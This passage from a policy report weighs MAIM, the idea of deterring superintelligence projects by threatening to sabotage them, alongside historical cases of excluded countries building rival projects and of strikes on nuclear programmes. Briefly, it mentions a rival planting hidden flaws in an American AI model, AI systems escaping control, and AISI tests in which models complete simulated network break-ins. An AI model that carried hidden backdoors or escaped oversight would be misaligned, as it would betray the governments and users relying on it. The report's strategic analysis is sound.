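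Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks this turns the logic of the Cold War upside down. MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to stand ready to strike first at all times. Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that made MAD work and find each of them missing or doubtful in MAIM. The main differences are these:

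| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack, which nobody could mistake | Progress towards superintelligence, which may be gradual |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Stops or delays the project |
| What keeps the peace | Weapons that can survive a first strike | Projects that remain open to sabotage |
| Chance that the response works | Very high | Unknown |
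| Need to know who attacked | Essential | Small, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. Because MAIM does not depend on retaliation, it matters less whether a country's forces survive an attack or whether the victim can identify the attacker. If a project's training runs keep failing, the project slows down no matter who caused the failures. They prefer to compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, in which the United States used force before Iran had a bomb.

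That answers part of the criticism. But a victim that mistakes sabotage for a software fault loses some time without learning what its rival will tolerate, and the escalation ladder is meant to communicate those limits. The comparison with Iran is also limited because Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack.

### Watching a rival's progress

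A threat to stop a project at a certain point is of little use if the government making it cannot tell when the project has reached that point. Jason Ross Arnold makes this case in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which cannot be photographed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

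Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies could make sense of it. They would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories, some with several sites, and Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. Both governments would have reason to understate their progress. The spying itself could also cause trouble, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its secrets too, and the rival may not know which the agent intended to do.

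The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake this for a dash to superintelligence, or it might miss a powerful new kind of model until it was too late. A rough calculation with invented figures suggests how common false alarms could be. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a rival is about to attempt a dash to superintelligence, and that an intelligence agency judges the matter correctly 90 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such years, the agency would catch 45 of 50 real attempts and raise 95 false alarms in the other 950 years. About two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

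Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They note that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice. They also want inspections to supplement spying, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give each side the leverage to demand them.

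David Abecassis finds this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a global halt to frontier AI development. He argues that a government cannot credibly threaten to act on violations it cannot detect, so it cannot use that threat to win the inspections it needs to detect them. It would have to threaten something else, such as targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, and the other side would have every reason to resist the blackmail.

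A central project would change this problem but not solve it. One organisation with a few large sites would be easier to find than a dozen companies, but a government would probably keep secrets better than the companies do. A rival that could see the buildings without knowing what went on inside might assume the worst.

### Drawing a red line

Abecassis's main complaint is about red lines. To be useful, a red line must lie on every route to the outcome a government wants to prevent. The government must also be able to see when someone crosses it and explain to others where it is. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research.

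MIRI regards this as about the latest point at which the line could be drawn. A country could stop just short of it, with AI systems writing most of its software, and then cross it and gain a decisive advantage before anyone responded. It could also advance by "salami slicing", taking steps so small that none seems worth a fight. AI already speeds up AI research, and better models speed it up more, so there may be no day when anything obviously changes.

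Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make automated research possible, would not help much. A model that is good at ordinary programming is likely to be good at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after its initial training. A foreign government would have to make these judgments from outside the project.

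Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has yet taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. Laws that require "reasonable" behaviour are also inexact, but courts enforce them and people adjust. IAPS adds that no public rule fixes when a NATO country would shoot down a Russian jet in its airspace, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if it knew that none would. If warnings fail, a little early sabotage can show a country that it has gone too far.

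These examples are of limited help with AI. Everyone can see that a blackout has happened or that a jet has intruded, even if nobody agreed beforehand on the response. With AI, the rivals may disagree about whether anything has happened at all. An uncertain penalty can still deter people, but only if they have some idea of what would trigger it.

MIRI would set the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor factories and data centres far more easily than research, and would have longer to respond. But this threshold would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI along with the dangers. A central project would also cross it while still under construction, long before it had a dangerous system.

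### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubt that either country could do what MAIM requires. The attacker would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, and they think neither country could do so without nuclear weapons. They also warn that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The attacker's leaders would be starting a war based on an intelligence estimate, but if they waited for better evidence, the other side might reach superintelligence first and be able to block the attack.

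Cyberattacks are less drastic but still dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war. Washington might also fail to take China's threats seriously, since China has a history of issuing "final warnings" followed by little action.

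Defenders again answer this objection with the escalation ladder. A government would start with small attacks rather than missiles, and each one would make its next threat more believable. Hendrycks and Khoja also picture the targets differently, as enormous data centres and a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. The two sides may be counting the attacks needed for different goals. Disrupting one training run could take a single successful attack, while destroying a country's ability to start another might take hundreds.

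A central project would narrow the gap between those numbers by concentrating the targets, which would make the threat easier to carry out. But the target would be a project of the American government, perhaps a military one, and a president would find an attack on it harder to ignore than an attack on a private company.

### How much time sabotage would buy

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the attacks would achieve enough even if a government ordered them. The victim could rebuild its data centres, move its work elsewhere, or spread it over many sites. MIRI adds that developers track their training runs closely and can return to the last undamaged version, losing only some of their progress. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of its potential targets.

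Whether a delay matters depends on how far ahead the project is. In the invented example at the beginning, the merged American project finished in month 30 and a rival that sped up finished in month 40. Sabotage that delayed the American project by six months would leave it ahead, but a year's delay would put it behind.

Deterring the leader from starting the project is harder than delaying it. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to the leader, the attempt costs 1, and it has an 80 per cent chance of success if nobody interferes. The attempt is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 1, or 7. If sabotage halves the chance of success, the attempt is still worth 3, so the leader should go ahead. Sabotage alone would deter the leader only if it cut the chance below 10 per cent. If it only halves the chance, the rival also has to threaten a punishment that outweighs the remaining 3, such as attacks on things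 unrelated to AI. MIRI also concludes, without using numbers, that denying the leader success is probably too weak a deterrent when the gain is so large, and that MAIM would have to rely on the more dangerous threat of punishment.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a country has little to lose by ignoring the threat, because it would lose its AI programme whether it gave in or was attacked.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to continue. That country would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. It would also have some reason to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, above all an intelligence recursion. And if it dismissed demands for talks and inspections, its rivals would know what it intended and could consider "sober next steps". They do not say what those steps are, but the upper rungs of the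 escalation ladder are missile attacks and wider war.

IAPS also mentions that a rival might plant hidden flaws in an American model, or just claim to have done so. A government that could not trust its own systems would hesitate to use them in weapons or military planning, and would find it harder to turn a lead in AI into dominance.

### Secure against thieves, open to saboteurs

MAIM also places conflicting demands on security. Barnett and Scher, who like Abecassis work at MIRI, observe that the main AI projects would need security strong enough to keep terrorists and other private groups from stealing their models, but weak enough for other governments to see what the projects were doing and sabotage them. Few security measures would stop the first group without also stopping the second. Delaney suggests that Americans who favour MAIM should not want their data centres to have the highest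 level of cybersecurity, which would be a strange thing to ask of a national project.

Too much security could make the standoff more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence, arguing that it slows both sides down whereas a race speeds them up. But it warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation it calls dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher suggest that this could happen by itself, as each side used up its methods of sabotage and the other strengthened its defences.

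The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney described stealing a model's weights as arguably a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. If so, the most stable project might be one whose weights China could steal, because China could then keep up without sabotaging it. But such a project could not protect the lead it was created to secure.

Barnett and Scher think stability depends on how well each side can monitor and sabotage the other's projects, and on the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to advance secretly from permitted AI to something dangerous. Governments could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. MAIM would then have become arms control. Hendrycks and Khoja would welcome this, since they see deterrence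 as a way to get wary governments to accept inspections. Both countries might still build unsafe systems for economic reasons.

### What changed in 2026

AI was mainly a potential target for government attacks when the debate began, but it has since become much more capable of carrying them out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a 32-step simulated break-in to a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the next best model completed an average of 16 steps. AISI also reports a jump in cyber ability with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

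The results make the lower rungs of the ladder look more usable than they did in early 2025, though they do not show that an AI could cripple a guarded data centre, because nobody was actively defending the simulated network. More countries may also be able to reach those rungs. In AISI's 2025 tests, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in cyber ability. The gap later narrowed, although the institute cautions that downloadable models may not match the most recent jumps. If criminals and small states can attack a laboratory, its government will find it harder to tell whether an attack is a warning from a rival power.

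Better AI can also help defenders, and the country with the best models would be able to use them first. A central project could therefore become harder to sabotage as it approached superintelligence, when its rivals would most want to stop it. That would encourage them to act early.

Official attitudes are harder to read. Gunitsky (2026) reports in *We're all going to die?* that China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. This shows that a senior Chinese official regards American AI as a security threat, though the fear is of cyberattack more than of permanent subordination. Mazarr, however, sees no sign that either government expects a sudden moment of strategic defeat. Most reports he has seen describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.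 CNAS notes that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussions, which could eventually be used to communicate red lines.

### The critics' alternatives

Mazarr proposes replacing the threats with a "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would watch foreign AI programmes as closely as it could and keep investing, so that it never fell decisively behind. Above all, it would make itself hard to cripple by dispersing, concealing and defending its AI facilities, and by preparing its infrastructure and population to keep going through a disaster.

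He thinks this would be enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to test discoveries and factories would still have to make products, so no single moment would give one country power over all the rest. He sees a more urgent danger in a series of smaller emergencies, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI system out of control, and threatening Chinese data centres would do nothing about most of these. He grants that promises between two governments so distrustful of each other would have limited value, and that leaders who expected a sudden leap might still be tempted to attack.

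Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar case in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND. The name recalls the Cold War idea that a country whose forces can ride out a surprise attack does not have to fire at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an enemy's fast-changing AI-enabled forces. Rather than trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down, their strategy is meant to avoid disaster during the race, whatever course it takes, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards.

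Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher option, in which the United States would fortify its AI projects, hide their progress, and promise massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines.

All of these alternatives involve making AI projects harder to attack, which is where they conflict most directly with MAIM. Mazarr believes that strong protection calms a rivalry because nobody gains from an attack that will fail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a secretive and heavily fortified race to cause panic. Much depends on how suddenly power would shift. If it shifts slowly, a fortified project threatens nobody at any particular moment, and protection removes the temptation to attack. If an intelligence explosion could give one country a decisive lead within a year, rivals would be most frightened by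 a project they can neither see into nor stop, and they would have a reason to attack before its fortifications are complete.

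## When excluded countries built their own

An excluded power can build its own project instead of attacking a rival's. The Soviet Union and Britain built atomic bombs after the United States kept its nuclear knowledge to itself. China built a satellite navigation system after Europe shut it out of a joint one, and a space station after the United States kept it out of the International Space Station.

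These countries may have wanted their own versions all along, so their projects don't prove that exclusion produces counterprojects. Offering China a share in a central AGI project could prevent a Chinese one if exclusion is the cause, but could at best slow it down if China wants its own AGI anyway. Even a delay would be useful, because in the invented example at the beginning, a rival that sped up by eight months cancelled the benefit of the American merger.

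Dates are the simplest evidence of whether exclusion caused a country to build its own project. A project that began before the exclusion cannot be a result of it, although it may have grown because of it. A sudden rise in money, staff or urgency after the exclusion suggests that the exclusion sped up the project, as long as nothing else that could explain the rise happened at the same time. Leaders' private statements are also useful evidence, as is whether other countries in the same position built anything.

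| Case | What had already begun | Exclusion | Result | Time from exclusion to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Small research project, 1942 | US monopoly, August 1945 | First test, August 1949 | 4 years |
| British bomb | Approval of a plutonium reactor, December 1945 | US Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | First test, October 1952 | 6 years |
| BeiDou navigation system | First satellites, 2000 | Loss of any real say in Galileo, by 2007 | Global service, July 2020 | 13 years |
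| Tiangong space station | Plan for a station, 1992 | Wolf Amendment, April 2011 | Completion, late 2022 | 11½ years |

On dates alone, exclusion started none of these projects, so the argument is mostly about how much it sped them up.

### The Soviet bomb

Soviet physicists were working on nuclear chain reactions before the United States had a bomb project, but the German invasion in 1941 stopped their work. Around the time of the invasion, two of them calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

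That October, a spy sent Moscow a secret British report concluding that a bomb was possible within a few years. Moscow did nothing with it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Work resumed only in September 1942, when the Soviet State Defense Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to find out whether a uranium bomb was feasible (Decree No. 2352, 1942).

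The best intelligence came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, from 1944. He described the plutonium bomb in detail and revealed that plutonium atoms sometimes split by themselves, which complicates the design. Soviet scientists had not discovered this because they had no plutonium to test.

Stalin's government knew a great deal about the Manhattan Project and still gave its own project a low priority. Holloway estimates that the Soviet project had at most about 1,000 people in early 1945. In May its leaders asked for another 400.

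That changed after Hiroshima. On 20 August, two weeks after the bombing, the Soviet State Defense Committee created a Special Committee under Beria to oversee everything from uranium mining to bomb production, and ordered him to expand atomic espionage. According to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's account of Holloway's book, Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, to "ask for whatever you like." By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union made this effort even though the war had killed 26 or 27 million of its citizens and wrecked much of the country.

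The Soviet project's main shortage was uranium. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, says that the United States and its partners had secretly secured 97 per cent of the world's known supply. This slowed the Soviet project considerably but did not stop it. Soviet investigators found a hidden store in Germany, which saved them about a year. *Trinity at Dubna* (Reed and Kramish, 1996), by two American nuclear veterans, reports that more than 250 survey teams then found 50 deposits at home. Uranium had seemed rare mainly because few people had looked for it. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but a country short of chips cannot fix the shortage by surveying its own land.

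The Soviet Union started its first reactor in December 1946 and tested its first bomb 32 months later, on 29 August 1949. The Americans had taken 31 months between the same two steps. The test astonished the US government, although it came about two years later than Kurchatov's original timetable.

Espionage certainly helped. In June 1946 the USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) set out plans for two bombs, the first modelled on the American plutonium design. Estimates of the time saved vary:

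- The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission put Fuchs's contribution at one to two years, according to a newspaper report from November 1950, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*.
- History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a later estimate of six months to two years.
- Holloway's book gives 1951 or 1952 as the likely date of a Soviet bomb without any intelligence about the American one, which implies a saving of about two or three years.

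These are all guesses about what would have happened without spying, but they agree that the Soviet project would still have succeeded, only later. Reed and Kramish explain that spying could not have done more because, although spies could obtain a design, practical skills such as handling reactor fuel or working plutonium metal were almost impossible to steal. One Soviet method for purifying plutonium worked about a thousand times less well than its designers had predicted, so chemists had to redevelop the process from scratch.

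The Soviet Union built its bomb without shielding its workers from radiation. In 1949, more than 30 per cent of workers at the reprocessing plant received between 100 and 400 rads, compared with an American limit of 5 rads a year in the 1990s. Managers set some deadlines to fall on Stalin's birthday. This is a bad precedent for AGI, because a rushed AGI project might also harm people outside the project.

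Exclusion may not have caused the Soviet bomb programme. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if President Truman had told him about the American one in advance. A franker approach might have done less damage to relations, but Stalin saw the American monopoly as the danger and a Soviet bomb as the obvious answer. The Soviet crash programme was already ten months old when the United States proposed international control in the Baruch Plan.

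It is harder to say what hastened the Soviet project, because in August 1945 Stalin learned all at once that the bomb worked, that the Americans would use it, and that only they had it. Before Hiroshima, the Soviet Union was already excluded from the American project and well informed about it, but hardly reacted. This suggests the demonstration mattered more than the exclusion, although a country fighting for survival had other reasons to postpone an expensive experiment. If the demonstration did matter more, the announcement of a central AGI project might alarm Beijing less than the project's first spectacular success.

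American leaders also badly misjudged their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in November 1945 that a secret Soviet effort would probably take 15 to 20 years. In September 1948 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts. Groves was right about the obstacles, including the uranium shortage and ruined industry, but did not allow for how much Stalin would make the country sacrifice. The lead lasted about four years, so a government that had planned on ten years for safety work would have run out of time.

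### The British bomb

Britain had joined the Manhattan Project in 1943. British scientists had already done much of the early research on the bomb, and Churchill had decided in the summer of 1941 to build one, before the American project existed.

The US Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, also called the McMahon Act, ended this partnership. The historian Andrew Brown notes that the bill at first allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. The final version made sharing restricted data, whether civilian or military, punishable by death. The United States took the act to replace the wartime agreements.

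The dates suggest that the British bomb was not a response to the Act. British officials were making contingency plans for plutonium by September 1945. In November Churchill, by then leader of the opposition, told Parliament he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody objected. According to the British Academy's chronology, ministers approved a plutonium reactor at Windscale on 18 December, eight months before the Act. *What's the context?* (2022), a post on the British government's history blog, quotes the historian Peter Hennessy, who saw an "atomic bias" in everything the responsible committee discussed.

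Exclusion probably did make Britain more determined to build a bomb. In October 1946 two economic ministers argued that the country could not afford £30–40 million for a uranium plant. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, insisted that Britain must have the bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and won. An official at the meeting later recalled that Bevin was smarting from a conversation with the American secretary of state. A small group of ministers formally approved the bomb in January 1947, and Britain tested it off Australia in October 1952.

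Britain took longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. It spent less and had no forced labour, and its scientists had to rediscover some of what their former American colleagues already knew. So the Act may have made ministers more determined to have a bomb while also making them wait longer for it.

Like Britain, Canada had been a wartime partner, and the same Act cut it off. It had uranium and a reactor but never built a bomb. Evidently exclusion was not enough, and a country also had to see itself as a power that needed such a weapon, as Britain did and as China and Russia surely do.

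The British bomb eventually helped to reverse the exclusion. In 1958, after Britain had tested hydrogen bombs, the United States agreed to share nuclear weapons information with it again. A counterproject can therefore help an excluded country regain access, at least if that country is an ally.

### From Galileo to BeiDou

Galileo is Europe's alternative to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. In October 2003 the European Union approved an agreement to bring China into the project, and the EU's transport commissioner welcomed it as a sign of confidence in Galileo (Times Higher Education, *GALILEO*, 2003). China promised €200 million, about 6 per cent of the estimated cost. In 2005 the next transport commissioner said that China should stay in the project "until the end" (AFP, 2005).

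A year later, European transport ministers leaned towards keeping China off the body that would own Galileo, according to SpaceNews. Governments outside Europe would also have no access to its encrypted signal for official use. By 2007 China had lost its role in major decisions, partly for security reasons and partly because the original financing plan had collapsed. "We were invited, and then we were uninvited," a representative of China's state space contractor later said, according to Inside GNSS's *Brussels View*.

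China started its own system, BeiDou, in 1994 and launched the first satellites in 2000, before it joined Galileo. By the Chinese government's account, work on the second generation began in 2004, only a year after it joined. Chinese officials told Europeans in the spring of 2006 that the system would become global, while the ministers were still debating China's role in Galileo. BeiDou offered regional service from 2012 and global service from 2020.

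Taking part in Galileo may have helped China build BeiDou more than being thrown out did. In *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay*, Dinerman says he thinks one of China's aims in joining was to learn how to build an independent system. China also ordered 18 to 20 atomic clocks from a Swiss company that was making them for Galileo. They were about a third as accurate as Galileo's equivalents, but the company's head expected Chinese scientists to catch up within three or four years anyway.

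China said it might broadcast its military signal on the frequencies reserved for Galileo's encrypted one, so that nobody could jam one without jamming the other. Some European officials suspected a bluff. The threat could have been a way of demanding access to the encrypted signal. If so, a better offer might have led China to build a BeiDou that conflicted less with Galileo, but it is much less likely that China would have given up BeiDou altogether. A Chinese legislator said in 2006 that the country's needs were large enough for both systems.

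Stronger evidence would have to come from Chinese budgets and internal decisions. A jump in BeiDou's funding after 2006 would suggest that exclusion sped up the program, while a schedule fixed in 2004 and then followed would not. Inside GNSS describes rapid Chinese progress by 2009, while Galileo was falling behind, but that fits both explanations.

Europe built Galileo even though GPS was free and most EU members were American allies. *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* reports that American analysts asked why Brussels would spend €3.6 billion to duplicate GPS. Europeans already had the benefits of GPS, but they wanted a system that Washington could not switch off. Countries that received the benefits of a consortium's AGI without any control over it might likewise still want their own.

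### The Tiangong space station

China has never been a partner in the International Space Station, which the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada began assembling in 1998. In 2007 a Chinese vice-minister said China hoped to join, but the United States did not pursue the idea. In April 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress specifically allows it. Congress has kept renewing the amendment.

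China completed its own station, Tiangong, in late 2022. Of the four cases, this is the weakest for exclusion as a cause, though popular accounts often attribute the station to the amendment. In 1992, China's leaders approved a plan to move from crewed flights to a small laboratory and then to a permanent station. They authorised the station itself in 2010. The first laboratory, Tiangong-1, was launched five months after the amendment passed, far too soon to be a response to it.

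There is also little sign that the amendment sped up China's space station. China planned to launch the core module in about 2018, but a rocket failure in 2017 delayed it until 2021. New urgency would probably have brought a larger budget or an earlier target date after 2011, and the public timetable shows no earlier date.

An invitation in the 1990s, before China had sent anyone into space, might still have persuaded its leaders to contribute a module to the international station and drop the rest of their own space station plan. But that plan was older than the international station, and China's behaviour in Galileo suggests that it would have joined the shared project and kept its own.

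The amendment may have had more influence on who uses Tiangong. After being left out of one consortium, China became the host of another. In 2019 it and the United Nations chose nine experiments for the station, with participants from 17 countries.

### Where the comparison with AGI breaks down

People who write about AI often draw on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so, and argues that such analogies can inform policy even when the technologies differ a great deal. The economic historian Adam Tooze is more suspicious of them in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026), because he thinks people choose historical parallels that comfort them. The nuclear arms race did not end in nuclear war, so comparing AI to it implies that AI will turn out well too.

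In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) accepts part of the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI, because in both cases a great deal depends on individuals. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the heads of a few AI companies decide when to release systems that could eventually harm millions of people. But harm from AI comes later, when other people misuse what a company has released, whereas governments have never released nuclear weapons for general use. Gibbons would rather give the US government more time to deal with these dangers than have it race.

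A counterproject would also look different in AI because private companies lead the field. Tooze, writing in Caixin (2026), a Chinese business publication, traces AI to the technical and commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. In 1945 the Soviet Union could multiply the size of its atomic bomb project several hundred times because it had started with about a thousand people. China already has a large AI industry. A crash programme there would redirect and enlarge existing companies, so the increase would probably be proportionally smaller and harder for outsiders to notice.

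Commercial use also makes exclusion less complete. Foreign engineers can learn something from any AI product they can use, whereas the Soviet Union could not buy a bomb to study. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that trained models are software, which companies want to distribute widely because that is how they make money. BeiDou is a closer parallel than the bomb, since satellite navigation also has civilian customers and its makers buy parts on the open market.

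An AI model could be copied far more quickly than the bomb was. Even with a detailed description of the American bomb, the Soviet Union needed four years and a huge new industry to make one, whereas a thief with a model's weights would need only enough computers to run it. A spy today may therefore save a country more time than the year or two that Fuchs saved the Soviet Union. But Soviet scientists could use the stolen information only because they were already very good. A country that stole a model would likewise need skilled researchers, which China has, to improve it, or it would soon be out of date.

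Finally, the bomb had an obvious test. American scientists found debris from the Soviet explosion in rainwater, and one of them used it to work out that the plutonium came from a reactor that had been running for about a year. The arrival of AGI would produce no comparable evidence. According to AI Frontiers, a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. Gordin adds that even in the 1940s forecasters disagreed about whether having the bomb meant a first test, a stockpile, or a bomber that could reach America. This confusion would be worse with AGI. A leader might keep relying on a lead it had already lost, and an excluded power that had caught up might keep rushing because it did not know it could stop.

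## When countries attacked a rival's programme, and when they held back

Countries have sometimes tried to stop a rival's weapons programme by force. They have bombed reactors and sabotaged enrichment plants, and in 2026 Iran flew drones into commercial data centres. But governments have often considered such attacks and decided against them. Outside wars already under way, no great power has attacked another's nuclear programme.

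### How often it happens

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) was the first large statistical study of attacks on nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann and Kreps, both political scientists, collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They then tested which circumstances made either more likely.

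Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941. Most happened during wars that had begun for other reasons. Allied commandos and bombers attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq struck each other's reactors in the 1980s, and American aircraft bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Israel carried out the only two attacks that were not part of a wider war, on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007.

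A country is considerably more likely to attack a rival's nuclear programme if the two have a history of violent conflict. Israel bombed Iraq, which had fought it in 1948 and 1973, but did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because Israel and Algeria had never fought a major war. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the study behind this finding, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), with its original data and code, and got the same figure for violent conflict. This confirms the calculation, but not every conclusion drawn from it.

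Authoritarian countries are also more likely to be attacked. Every country without nuclear weapons that was attacked in this way was undemocratic, even though democracies such as Britain, France and India also built bombs. Fuhrmann argues this is because other governments expect autocrats to be more reckless with nuclear weapons.

If the same pattern held for AGI, an American attack on a Chinese project would be more likely than a Chinese attack on an American one, because the two countries fought each other in Korea but only China is authoritarian. This fits RAND's view that a country is more likely to attack to keep its own AGI monopoly than to prevent someone else's. The pattern is weak evidence, though, because Israel and the United States carried out many of the attacks, and Beijing may judge differently which governments are reckless. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona nuclear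 facility in 1967, and Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in 1984.

The study's most surprising result is that fear of retaliation or international condemnation does not seem to deter attacks. In individual cases, however, such fears often seem to have mattered. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, partly because Indian officials expected the world to condemn them. Fuhrmann himself thinks the likely military costs helped to dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea. One possible reason for the difference is that the targets in the study had no nuclear weapons, so an attacker could usually survive their retaliation. An attacker might not survive retaliation by a great power.

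### The American monopoly, 1945–50

While only the United States had nuclear weapons, some of its officers wanted to fight the Soviet Union before it built its own. "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit," one general said. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, connects this idea to theories of air power, which held that no defence could stop every bomber, so it made sense to attack first.

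The United States did not have the means to do this at first. It had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, and its military was shrinking fast. *Atomic Cowboys* (2026) describes American atomic power before 1950 as largely a paper tiger, and notes that the government planned to cut military spending from $49 billion to $15 billion in a single year. American planners doubted that atomic bombing would end a war. They expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe, which the Americans would then have to reconquer.

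American officials also overestimated their lead over the Soviet Union, and a government that thinks its rival is five or ten years from a bomb has little reason to start a terrible war this year. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb by the time the United States had a few hundred.

In early 1950 President Truman asked for a review of American aims in peace and war. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, the State Department's Policy Planning Staff took it on. The resulting paper, NSC-68, rejected preventive war. It said that an atomic attack would probably not force the Soviet Union to surrender, and that most Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly ruled out preventive war that June.

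This case is evidence against the idea that a country with a monopoly will fight to keep it. But the United States held back largely because of weakness and a bad forecast, and a country with AGI might not be restrained by either.

### China's bomb, 1963–64

President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be perhaps the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace how his government considered preventing the test. Kennedy once wondered aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple of them.

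In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon a list of ways to make China sign a nuclear test ban. The options included propaganda, blockades, sabotage, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called open force unrealistic because nothing would ensure that China kept to a treaty it had signed under duress. He also warned of retaliation, though he thought China might give in quickly rather than escalate if the Soviet Union cooperated.

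Kennedy therefore sent an envoy to sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in July. Khrushchev was not interested, and said having the bomb would make China more restrained. In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men so far into China would be shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

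Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, strengthened the case for restraint with two studies. In the first, he argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the American arsenal was so much larger and China mainly wanted to deter attacks on itself. In the second, in April 1964, he estimated that destroying China's facilities would delay its nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years. China would then rebuild, probably underground and with better air defences, and might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

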